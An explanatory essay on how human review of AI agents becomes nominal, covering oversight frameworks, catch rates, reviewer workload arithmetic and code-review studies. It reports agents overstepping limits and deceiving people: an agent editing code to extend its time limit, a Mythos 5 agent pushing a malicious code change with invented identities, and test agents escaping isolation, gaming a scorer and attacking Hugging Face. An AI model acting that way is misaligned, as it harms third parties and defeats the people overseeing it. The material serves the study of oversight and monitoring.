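# Why human oversight of AI agents becomes nominal: scale, missing expertise and over-trust

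## AI agents, their actions and the people who review them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and changing things outside itself. Agents write and run code, fill in web forms, send email, move money and edit company records. Because agents make mistakes, the firms that build and use them usually have a person approve their actions, watch them work or check the results. That person is the reviewer, whatever their job title, and is very often the user who gave the agent its task. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but having a reviewer does not ensure that the reviewer changes what the agent does.

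### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) distinguish AI agents from basic chatbots, which produce one output per query. An agent carries out a series of steps that no person programmed or directly controls.

An AI agent acts through two parts, as Passi and Singh explain in *The Oversight Fallacy*. A language model turns the user's goal into a plan, and an "action layer" carries out the plan by calling tools. A tool is any software the model can operate by writing a command, such as a web browser, a file system or a bank's payment interface. The result of each call goes back to the model, which produces the next step and may revise the plan. The user therefore delegates some discretion as well as the labour, because the agent decides how to reach the goal.

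AI agents have no single accepted definition. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, require that the system plan and act by itself, and exclude programs that only complete a line of code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a broader definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it act.

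Suppose an office manager types "pay the cleaning company's March invoice" to an agent with access to the firm's mailbox, records and bank account. The run might go like this:

1. The agent searches the mailbox and opens the invoice. This changes nothing.
2. It looks up the order in the purchasing system and compares the amounts. This changes nothing either.
3. The account number on the invoice differs from the stored one, so the agent overwrites the supplier's record. A colleague could restore the old number in a minute, but any payment made before then goes to the new account. Consequential.
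4. It transfers the money. Consequential.
5. It emails a confirmation to the supplier. Consequential, because nobody can unsend it.
6. It marks the invoice as paid and reports to the manager that the job is done. Anyone can correct this later.

A consequential action is a step that is expensive or hard to undo. If a fraudster forged the invoice, the harm is complete when the agent makes the payment at step 4, possibly seconds after the manager pressed enter. A chatbot given the same request could at worst have given bad advice, which would have done no harm until someone acted on it.

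Mitchell and colleagues list other examples, including deleted files, unauthorised financial transactions and private data made public. Such actions are a small part of what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Claude itself classified the calls, one at a time. Nearly half of them came from software engineering, so the share could be quite different in a payments department.

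Agent developers offer two ways to get a person's consent. An approval prompt asks a person to allow one action, such as the transfer at step 4, before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the settings. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it made a narrower promise that the agent would request permission before actions "of consequence". Plan approval asks a person to consent to a whole course of action before the agent starts. The manager would see "find the invoice, check it against the order, pay it, confirm", and approve it once.

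### Four forms of oversight

Approval is only part of how people control an agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found four forms of oversight, which follow the order of the work.

A developer can set limits before the agent starts, which the interview study calls a priori control. These limits range from a list of things the agent may never delete to a standing file of instructions about the project. A limit enforced by other software, such as withholding access to a folder, blocks every action that would cross it without anyone having to watch. A written instruction works only if the agent follows it, and one developer reported that agents sometimes did and sometimes went off "on a tangent". Passi and Singh recount a case from Sakana AI, whose research agent exceeded the time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to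 extend the limit. Even a well-enforced limit doesn't prevent wrong actions within the permitted area, so an agent allowed to pay suppliers can still pay the wrong one.

Developers also planned with the agent. They revised drafts with it, divided the task into small pieces and sometimes wrote the few crucial lines themselves. Plan approval is part of this form of oversight, and it reveals misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. One developer gave the example of a high-level plan for a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent writes that one stop into the code, whereas a programmer would add a setting for how long the break lasts. Discussing the plan can expose such a gap, but it cannot stop the agent from departing from the plan or settle matters the plan leaves out. In the invoice task, nobody reading the plan could have objected to the new account number, because the agent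 had not yet opened the invoice.

Once the agent is running, a person can watch the log of its actions and pause or stop it. An approval prompt belongs to two forms of oversight, because someone switches it on before the run and answers it during the run. Watching can prevent harm that the plan and limits did not cover, if the person recognises the problem before the next step happens. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. The developers in the interviews rarely watched. Most of the production work they delegated took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute, which left little to watch. One developer found that redirecting an agent halfway did not work, so he had to stop it, rewrite his request and start again.

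The developers discussed reviewing the agent's work afterwards more than any other form of oversight. They read through the changed files, ran tests and asked the agent for corrections. After each correction they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have altered something elsewhere. Such a review can catch errors that nobody anticipated, provided the reviewer can see evidence of them, but it cannot undo an action. This matters less for programmers, because new code usually remains a draft until someone adds it to the product, so they can still review it before it affects customers. With bank transfers, the money has gone by the time a reviewer opens the day's list of payments, and the firm can only ask for it back. Review habits that work well for developers may therefore protect a payments department much less.

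### In the loop and on the loop

The safeguard is usually called "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues define this as an approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace it to aviation, where the human was there to prevent accidents; the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human was there to authorise the use of force; and machine learning, where the human supplied responses for further training. An agent's user can end up doing all three at once.

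In the stricter sense that matters for consequential actions, a "human in the loop" is a person whose approval the agent stops and waits for. A "human on the loop" supervises an agent that proceeds by itself, and can step in to halt or correct it. The two are easiest to tell apart when the person does nothing, because a payment then stays unsent with a human in the loop but goes out with a human on the loop.

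People use "human in the loop" loosely, which makes statistics based on it imprecise. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with a human in the loop in some way, but a person did not necessarily approve each of those calls. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

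Users of Claude Code tend to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn runs from the moment the agent starts working to the moment it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is consistent with that interpretation, but the data can't show how many wrong actions users failed to interrupt.

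### How far autonomy has grown

Published figures on autonomy measure different things and are easy to confuse. The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents that succeed at a two-hour task typically finish it several times faster than a person would.

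Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart in December 2025, had a time horizon of nearly five hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes as "at least" 16 hours, because the test had too few hard tasks. In January, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's next round of measurements, which used a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a human working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

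How much of this carries over to ordinary work is disputed. METR built its earlier suite from self-contained tasks that a program can score. When it asked models to do something more open-ended, designing new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks agents really complete are far below the benchmark figures, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, support his view of the current level. In October 2026 agents completed only 46% of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March.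 For four- to eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Even if this growth falls short of the boldest forecasts, it is fast for the people who have to check the work.

Agents run on their own for much shorter periods than any of these task lengths. In Anthropic's data from Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew, with the longest 0.1% rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 before falling back somewhat.

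The number of agents may matter more to a reviewer than the length of any one run. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Together they made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly a thousand a day for each agent running. Most of these were presumably minor steps such as opening a file. An automated monitor screened every action before the agent could take it and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 that month. A separate system reviewed the records afterwards. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Anthropic's staff also supervise the agents they direct, so those 50 transcripts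 are only part of the human oversight, but they give a rough idea of its scale relative to the agents' activity.

### A firm with payment agents and one reviewer

Few companies run 30,000 agents, but reviewers have difficulty at a far smaller scale. The example below is a hypothetical firm that uses agents to pay its suppliers, and all its numbers are invented.

The agents take 1,000 consequential actions a day, such as transferring money, changing stored bank details and messaging suppliers. Ten of these actions are wrong; for example, an agent sends money to the wrong account or pays an invoice twice. The firm's one reviewer has 360 working minutes a day for checking and does not know in advance which actions are wrong. A careful check takes 4 minutes per action and involves comparing the invoice, the order and the supplier's record. When a competent person does it, this check finds 80%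 of the errors in the actions it covers.

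## What makes oversight nominal rather than real

Oversight is real if the reviewer would notice a wrong action and stop or correct it. It is nominal if it exists on paper or on screen but would leave most wrong actions unchanged. Passi and Singh use the word in much the same way, for a pause button, approval prompt or progress report that looks like supervision but doesn't give the user what they need to act. Suppose the payment agents took 1,000 actions in a day and the firm's records show that the reviewer approved nearly all of them. Either a careful person or someone who pressed "approve" without reading could have produced those records, and there may have been no wrong action that day to reveal the difference.

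By this counterfactual test, oversight can be real for one kind of error and nominal for another. The firm's reviewer might spot an invoice that an agent paid twice, because both payments appear in the day's list, but miss a forged account number, because it looks like any other.

Whether oversight is nominal is also a matter of degree, since few reviewers are certain to catch or certain to miss an error. It can be measured by the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer identifies and stops. The phrase "most wrong actions" puts the line at half, but this is only a convention, and a catch rate of 60% would still be poor protection for large transfers. A reviewer with a catch rate of 20% provides nominal oversight but still stops two of the firm's ten wrong actions a day. This becomes a problem when the firm believes the reviewer is catching all ten.

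### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the person can change what the system does or the consequences of what it does. The firm's reviewer has it if a payment waits for their approval. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that nobody at the workplace acts on.

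Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would achieve. This knowledge need not be perfect. For the forged invoice, it would be enough to know that the account number had changed and that a phone call to the supplier would show whether the change was genuine.

A person has self-control if they can choose any of the actions available to them and carry it out, which includes staying focused on the task. Someone can lack self-control through no fault of their own. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

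Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, so the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk. A second duty can conflict with that aim. In one of the paper's examples, an HR manager has to keep hiring fair but also invite only the candidates who look best, and fairness sometimes means inviting others. A payments reviewer whose bonus depends on how fast suppliers are paid would face a similar conflict.

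Sterz and colleagues leave competence off the list because they think the other conditions already ensure that a person knows what to do and is able to do it. They also point out that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. On this account, a reviewer who never had access to the relevant facts is not morally responsible for missing an error, even if their job was to catch it.

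Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, developed a different list through fieldwork with scientists who were testing agents. Its four components are knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Knowledge and observation roughly correspond to epistemic access, and control and intervention to causal power. Separating knowledge from observation is useful for agents because a reviewer may understand agents well but not see what a particular one did, or may have its complete log and not understand it.

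Passi and Singh also argue that intervention depends on the other three components. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes to control the agent, but neglected knowledge and observation. They think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their list also makes timing explicit, while Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that weakens epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, as when a person has only a split second to override the system.

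Passi and Singh don't list the reviewer's state of mind as a separate component, though a bored or unwilling reviewer could have the necessary knowledge, view of the system and controls and still catch nothing. They address the reviewer's circumstances mainly by advising employers to provide time, training and authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies Sterz and colleagues' four conditions to interface design, says that designers may not be able to keep out someone with bad intentions, but can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating.

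Neither list removes the need for the counterfactual test. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because overseeing a factory robot takes different amounts of power and knowledge than overseeing an admissions system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. According to the paper, that reduction depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Detectability is a useful addition, since even an excellent reviewer will miss an error that leaves no trace. Once the catch rate has shown that a reviewer fails, the conditions are best used to find out why.

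### Absent oversight, single failures and deliberate delegation

Oversight is absent when nobody has the job of approving, watching or checking the agent's work. A wrong payment may do the same harm as it would under nominal oversight, but people behave differently. Managers may keep the agents' spending limits low when they know that nobody checks the payments, and raise them when they believe a reviewer does. The remedies also differ, because absent oversight needs a reviewer, whereas nominal oversight already has one who lacks something needed to do the job.

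Real oversight can also fail sometimes. Suppose a reviewer had time to check all 1,000 of the firm's daily actions and had an 80% chance of catching each of the ten wrong ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one wrong action would get through on roughly nine days out of ten. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that oversight is nominal. A single catch is also weak evidence that oversight is real, because a reviewer with only a 10% chance of catching each error would still catch at least one of the ten on about 65% of days.

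Some firms delegate on purpose. The payments firm might let its agents pay invoices under £200 to established suppliers without review, with the bank enforcing the £200 limit and a daily ceiling of £5,000. Nobody expects a person to catch a wrong payment, and the firm has decided how much it is willing to lose. The daily ceiling is important because a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total of many small ones. This becomes nominal oversight if the firm tells its auditors that a person reviews these payments, or if an employee has to click through them at the end of each day without the means to judge them.

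### Three hard cases

A reviewer who has never stopped an action may still provide real oversight if every action was correct, because what matters is whether they would have stopped a wrong one. Their record looks the same as that of a colleague who approves everything without reading it. Oversight that starts out real may also become nominal, because a long run of correct actions can make a careful reviewer less careful.

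Another reviewer reads everything but is not allowed to refuse a payment. They might notice every wrong action, but they have no causal power, so the oversight is nominal however diligent they are. It becomes real if they can pass the problem to someone who will act on it before the payment goes out. A harder case is a reviewer who can refuse but has to justify each refusal in a written report. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and refusing is the second kind here. They also suggest that a person who expects to have no good explanation may not override the system at all. If the paperwork leads the reviewer to let most doubtful payments through, the oversight is nominal despite the formal right to refuse.

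The third reviewer catches errors only after the money has gone. This reviewer fails the test for a transfer that the firm can't recover, because noticing the error is only half of the test. The evening check may still be real oversight of the supplier's record, which a colleague can correct, and of next month's payment to the forged account, which has not happened yet. Under the definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the reviewer would also get credit if a quick call to the bank recovered part of the money, because that reduces the harm. Even then, the firm should not count the original transfer as one that a person would have stopped.

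### Why an approval rate proves nothing

The approval rate is the share of actions a reviewer allows. The four imaginary reviewers below each review the firm's 1,000 daily actions, ten of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong actions stopped, of 10 | Correct actions refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses only the wrong actions | 10 | 0 | 99% |
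| Refuses ten correct actions over trivial formatting | 0 | 10 | 99% |
| Refuses everything unread | 10 | 990 | 0% |

A perfect reviewer and a useless one can both have an approval rate of 99%. The reason is easy to see in a formula. Let *e* be the share of actions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of correct actions that the reviewer refuses. Then:

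approval rate = 1 − *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, stopping all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Refusing about 1% of the correct actions lowers it by the same amount. Someone who knows only the approval rate therefore usually can't work out how many actions were wrong, how many of those the reviewer stopped, or how many correct actions the reviewer refused. An approval rate of 100% does prove that the reviewer stopped nothing, but it's possible that none of the actions were wrong.

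A reviewer who refuses everything stops all ten wrong actions without identifying any of them. The counterfactual test therefore includes whether the reviewer notices the error, and anyone measuring a catch rate should also count the correct actions the reviewer refused.

A firm can't calculate a reviewer's catch rate from ordinary records, because the total number of wrong actions includes those nobody has found. If the firm knows of eight wrong payments and its reviewer stopped all eight, the catch rate could be 100%, or it could be 10% with another 72 errors still undiscovered. The usual solution is to plant known errors among the real actions, with a safeguard that prevents them from taking effect, and count how many the reviewer stops. A reviewer who catches 10 of 50 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 20%, and the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 11%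 and 33%.

A firm could instead thoroughly re-examine a random sample of past actions. If one action in a hundred contains an error, it would have to check about 5,000 actions to find 50 errors. At four minutes per action, that would take more than 330 hours, and the auditors would still miss some errors. Planting errors takes far less time, but the result holds only for mistakes that resemble the planted ones, so a firm that planted 50 obvious duplicates would learn little about how well its reviewers catch forged account numbers.

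### A maintainer who refused malicious code

Human review did work in a July 2026 incident that began during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was measuring how well agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program and used invented identities to press for its approval. The program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the change.

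AISI's summary does not name the person who raised the alarm. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, who found the proposed change while looking for projects to work on and posted a public warning. The agent disputed the warning through two accounts, and Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt himself. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. This confirmed that the code was malicious. The maintainer eventually agreed and closed the request.

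The maintainer had causal power, because a proposed change stays out of the program until a maintainer accepts it. They had enough self-control to withstand the pressure, and their intentions presumably fitted the role, since the program was their own. Epistemic access is harder to judge. The maintainer could read the code rather than rely on the agent's description of it, but they also had a warning from someone who had tested it. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so it isn't known whether they would have noticed the problem without the warning. In this case, the combination of public code, an outsider who checked it independently and a maintainer with a veto passed the test. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was "narrow, resting on human vigilance".

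The maintainer was protecting a program and was not responsible for supervising AISI's agent. AISI's own real-time oversight was absent rather than nominal, because it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and several other recent incidents at AI developers. AISI says it is now introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions.

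The maintainer was also in a much better position than the payments reviewer, with only one proposal to judge, from a stranger, and with the full code available and no evident deadline. The payments reviewer must judge 1,000 actions a day from agents that the firm itself chose and that are right 99% of the time.

### The argument that a reviewer is not enough

Mitchell and colleagues write that the presence of an overseer "does not entail reliable oversight". The case for this can be set out as seven premises and a conclusion. Each premise could be false, so each comes with a description of the evidence that would refute it.

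1. **Real oversight needs time, attention, knowledge, evidence and warranted trust.** The reviewer must have time to examine an action, attend to it, know enough to judge it, see evidence that would reveal an error, and trust the agent no more than its reliability on the task justifies. A group of reviewers who lacked one of these and still caught most planted errors would refute this premise.
2. **Agents at scale take more consequential actions than reviewers have time to examine.** This fails wherever software can pick out a small number of actions for human review without leaving out many of the wrong ones. It is a serious possibility, given that only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were irreversible.
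3. **Reviewers pay less attention as mostly correct requests accumulate.** If reviewers caught planted errors as often at the five-hundredth approval prompt as at the fifth, the premise would be wrong.
4. **Agents do work that their reviewers don't know enough to judge.** The evidence against this would be that reviewers without specialist training catch about as many errors as specialists do, or that firms consistently give the job to specialists.
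5. **The evidence in front of reviewers often doesn't reveal the error.** To refute this, someone would have to show that most serious errors are visible in the plans, summaries and test results that reviewers normally see. In the AISI case, the malicious code was there for anyone to read and run.
6. **Reviewers come to trust agents more than the agents' reliability justifies.** This would be false if reviewers checked more closely on the kinds of task where agents fail more often. Sterz and colleagues note that people sometimes err in the other direction and override a system that was right.
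7. **Appointing a reviewer does not by itself supply what is missing.** Being accountable for the result might make people more attentive, which Sterz and colleagues consider possible. The premise would fail if firms that merely named a reviewer, without changing the workload, training or tools, then found that the reviewer caught most planted errors.

**Conclusion:** adding a reviewer does not by itself produce real oversight.

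The argument assumes that reviewers have the power to refuse, so the first premise does not include it. A reviewer without that power provides only nominal oversight, even of a single agent, so scale is not the cause in that case.

A reviewer needs time, attention, knowledge, evidence and an appropriate level of trust all at once, so refuting the premise about one of them would not be enough to show that oversight is real. If a reviewer had each of the five for 80% of actions, and they were unrelated, the reviewer would have all five for only about a third of actions. The true share would be somewhat higher because the failures overlap. For example, a rushed reviewer probably also pays less attention.

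This conclusion would hold even if agents undermined only one of the five in a given workplace. It does not show that most human oversight of agents is nominal, which would be true only if the shortages were common and severe enough to push catch rates below half. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires. If they are right, a reviewer who passes the test on appointment could fail it later with the same workload and tools.

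## More actions than reviewers can examine

Whether reviewers have time to examine what agents do is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *a* be the number of consequential actions that arrive per minute of working time, *s* the minutes that one check takes and *n* the number of reviewers. Then:

load = *a* × *s* / *n*

The load is the time needed to check every action divided by the time reviewers have. Careful review of the payments firm's 1,000 daily actions would take 4,000 minutes, and its one reviewer has 360. The load is therefore 11.1, so the firm would need more than 11 reviewers doing nothing else. If its one reviewer looked at every action, each would get 21.6 seconds, which is enough to read a name and an amount but hardly enough to open the invoice, the order and the supplier's record.

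### Why queues grow before reviewers run out of time

A reviewer with a load of 95% can still build up a backlog, because actions arrive unevenly and the reviewer can't save idle minutes from a quiet half-hour for the next busy one. As the load approaches 100%, less idle time remains to clear the backlog.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, actions that arrive at random, and checking times that follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few are very long. Let *T* be the mean time from an action's arrival to the end of its check. On average there are *a* × *T* actions waiting or under review, a result known as Little's law. A new action has to wait for all of these and then for its own check, and each takes *s* minutes on average. (With exponential times, this is true even of a check that the reviewer has already begun.) So *T* = *s* × (*a* × *T* +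 1), which gives:

*T* = *s* / (1 − load)

One reviewer can complete at most 90 careful checks a day. The model gives these results for smaller numbers:

| Actions arriving per day | Load | Mean time to clearance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | 50% | 8 minutes |
| 72 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 81 | 90% | 40 minutes |
| 85.5 | 95% | 80 minutes |
| 89 | 99% | 360 minutes |

Increasing the load from 72 to 85.5 actions a day adds 19% to the reviewer's work but quadruples the mean time to clear an action. At 89 actions a day, that mean is a full working day, although the reviewer could in principle check 90.

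These figures are long-run averages and depend on the assumptions. If every check took exactly 4 minutes, the mean time to clear an action at 95% load would be 42 minutes instead of 80, because no long check would hold up the rest. Bursts of work, such as a pile of invoices at the end of the month, would raise the mean. Reviewers who share one queue clear actions much faster than a reviewer working alone. Twelve of them would bring the firm's load down to 93%, and an action would take about 7 minutes to clear, compared with 54 minutes for a single reviewer at the same load. The firm could therefore check everything properly, but it would have to pay twelve people to review the agents' work.

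When the workload exceeds 100% of reviewers' capacity, the queue keeps growing, so the average wait never settles. One careful reviewer who can check 90 actions a day would leave 910 unchecked if 1,000 arrived daily. After five days, clearing the backlog would take about 50 days, even if no new actions arrived.

### Waiting, hurrying or letting actions pass

A firm that can't add reviewers or reduce the number of actions has three ways out.

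It can make the agents wait. Every action then gets a careful check, but the agents complete 90 actions a day instead of 1,000. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), having a person read every line of an agent's code "simply caps agentic throughput at human review capacity". *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) connects this to Goldratt's theory of constraints. According to that theory, speeding up one step doesn't raise the output of the whole process if a different step is the bottleneck.

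Speeding up to 21.6 seconds per action would only bring the reviewer's load down to 100%, and the queue would still never stabilize. Reaching 80% would require an average of about 17 seconds per action. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), warns that excessive requests for intervention can cause decision fatigue and rushed approvals. Loss of attention is a separate cause of failure from lack of time, though, because even a fully alert reviewer can't telephone a supplier in 17 seconds.

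Or the firm can check 90 actions carefully and let the other 910 pass unread. Firms can combine these responses without deciding to.

### Code review under load

Programmers have faced this problem for longer than most other people who work with agents, and their tools record it. They submit changes to a program as pull requests, which are sets of edits that a colleague normally reviews before someone merges them into the product.

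*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer doubled.

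The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines over the same period. If checking time rose in proportion to length, each reviewer's workload rose about three and a half times.

All three ways out appear in the records:

- **Waiting.** Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received a written human comment went from first edit to completion within about 63 hours. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.
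- **Hurrying.** The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed near 50%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Someone may of course read a change carefully and have nothing to add, so this is only indirect evidence of hurried checks.
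- **Letting changes pass.** The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, so many of the changes that no person read did get some kind of check.

The company roughly reached its target, so review did not simply become a bottleneck that slowed everything down. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. AI-written changes also did not lead to a disproportionate number of bug fixes by the same author over the next two weeks.

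Perhaps human review had never caught many serious errors, so the company lost little by doing less of it. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people would have caught. But the quality measures are coarse, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A merge rate means little once approval becomes easier to get, and when volume triples, a stable share of reverts means three times as many reverts. Neither measure counts outages or code that will be hard to maintain. The evidence supports the authors' conclusion that quality did not suddenly drop, but nothing stronger. Nobody planted errors to test the reviewers, so the share they caught before and after the change is unknown.

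Other data from companies looks worse. Faros's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from 22,000 developers whose employers use Faros's analytics software. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Median time in review rose by 441.5%, the number of pull requests merged without review by 31.3%, and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. The last figure conflicts with the flat reverts in the previous study and is hard to reconcile with Faros's other results. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%, which would suggest an increase of about 36% in incidents per pull request. The measures may cover different groups of teams. The comparison is correlational, and agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests by themselves.

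Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company. Among those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of code reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Similarly, 47% said that their reviews fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, and 19% said less often. Most respondents used AI to help them review and thought it made them faster, yet those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. Newman and colleagues suspect that this is because heavy workloads lead people to use the tools. Only 9% of the people they contacted gave usable answers, and overloaded reviewers may have been either more or less willing to respond than others.

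Evidence from open-source projects, whose code and reviews are public, is more mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the share was 29% for agents and 35% for people. Much of the 61% figure therefore seems to reflect which projects use agents, rather than how people treat agents' work.

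Human review of agent pull requests may even be increasing. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that over half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the figure for human pull requests, about 14%. They warn that such findings can reverse depending on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human ones. Oversight looks better if that developer is counted as an independent reviewer than as an author checking their own work.

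Studies also disagree about whether each check takes more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests in popular projects contained suspicious security patterns no more often than human ones, and needed no more follow-up work per line. A low error rate reduces the damage from missed checks, but it doesn't give reviewers more time.

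The load on reviewers has clearly grown at some companies, and at one of them human review became much thinner as a result. The open-source figures show that this isn't inevitable. None of these studies measured how many wrong changes reviewers stopped.

### 70,000 messages in five days

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how much agent activity reviewers can face in an extreme case. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible to solve as intended. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. This led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files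 between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Reading just the messages, at one minute each, would have taken one person 194 six-hour working days. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. A million tokens of ordinary English is around 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each transcript were a million tokens long, reading them all would take 65,000 hours.

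The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR describes these agents as often unreliable and hard to spot-check. One of them left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

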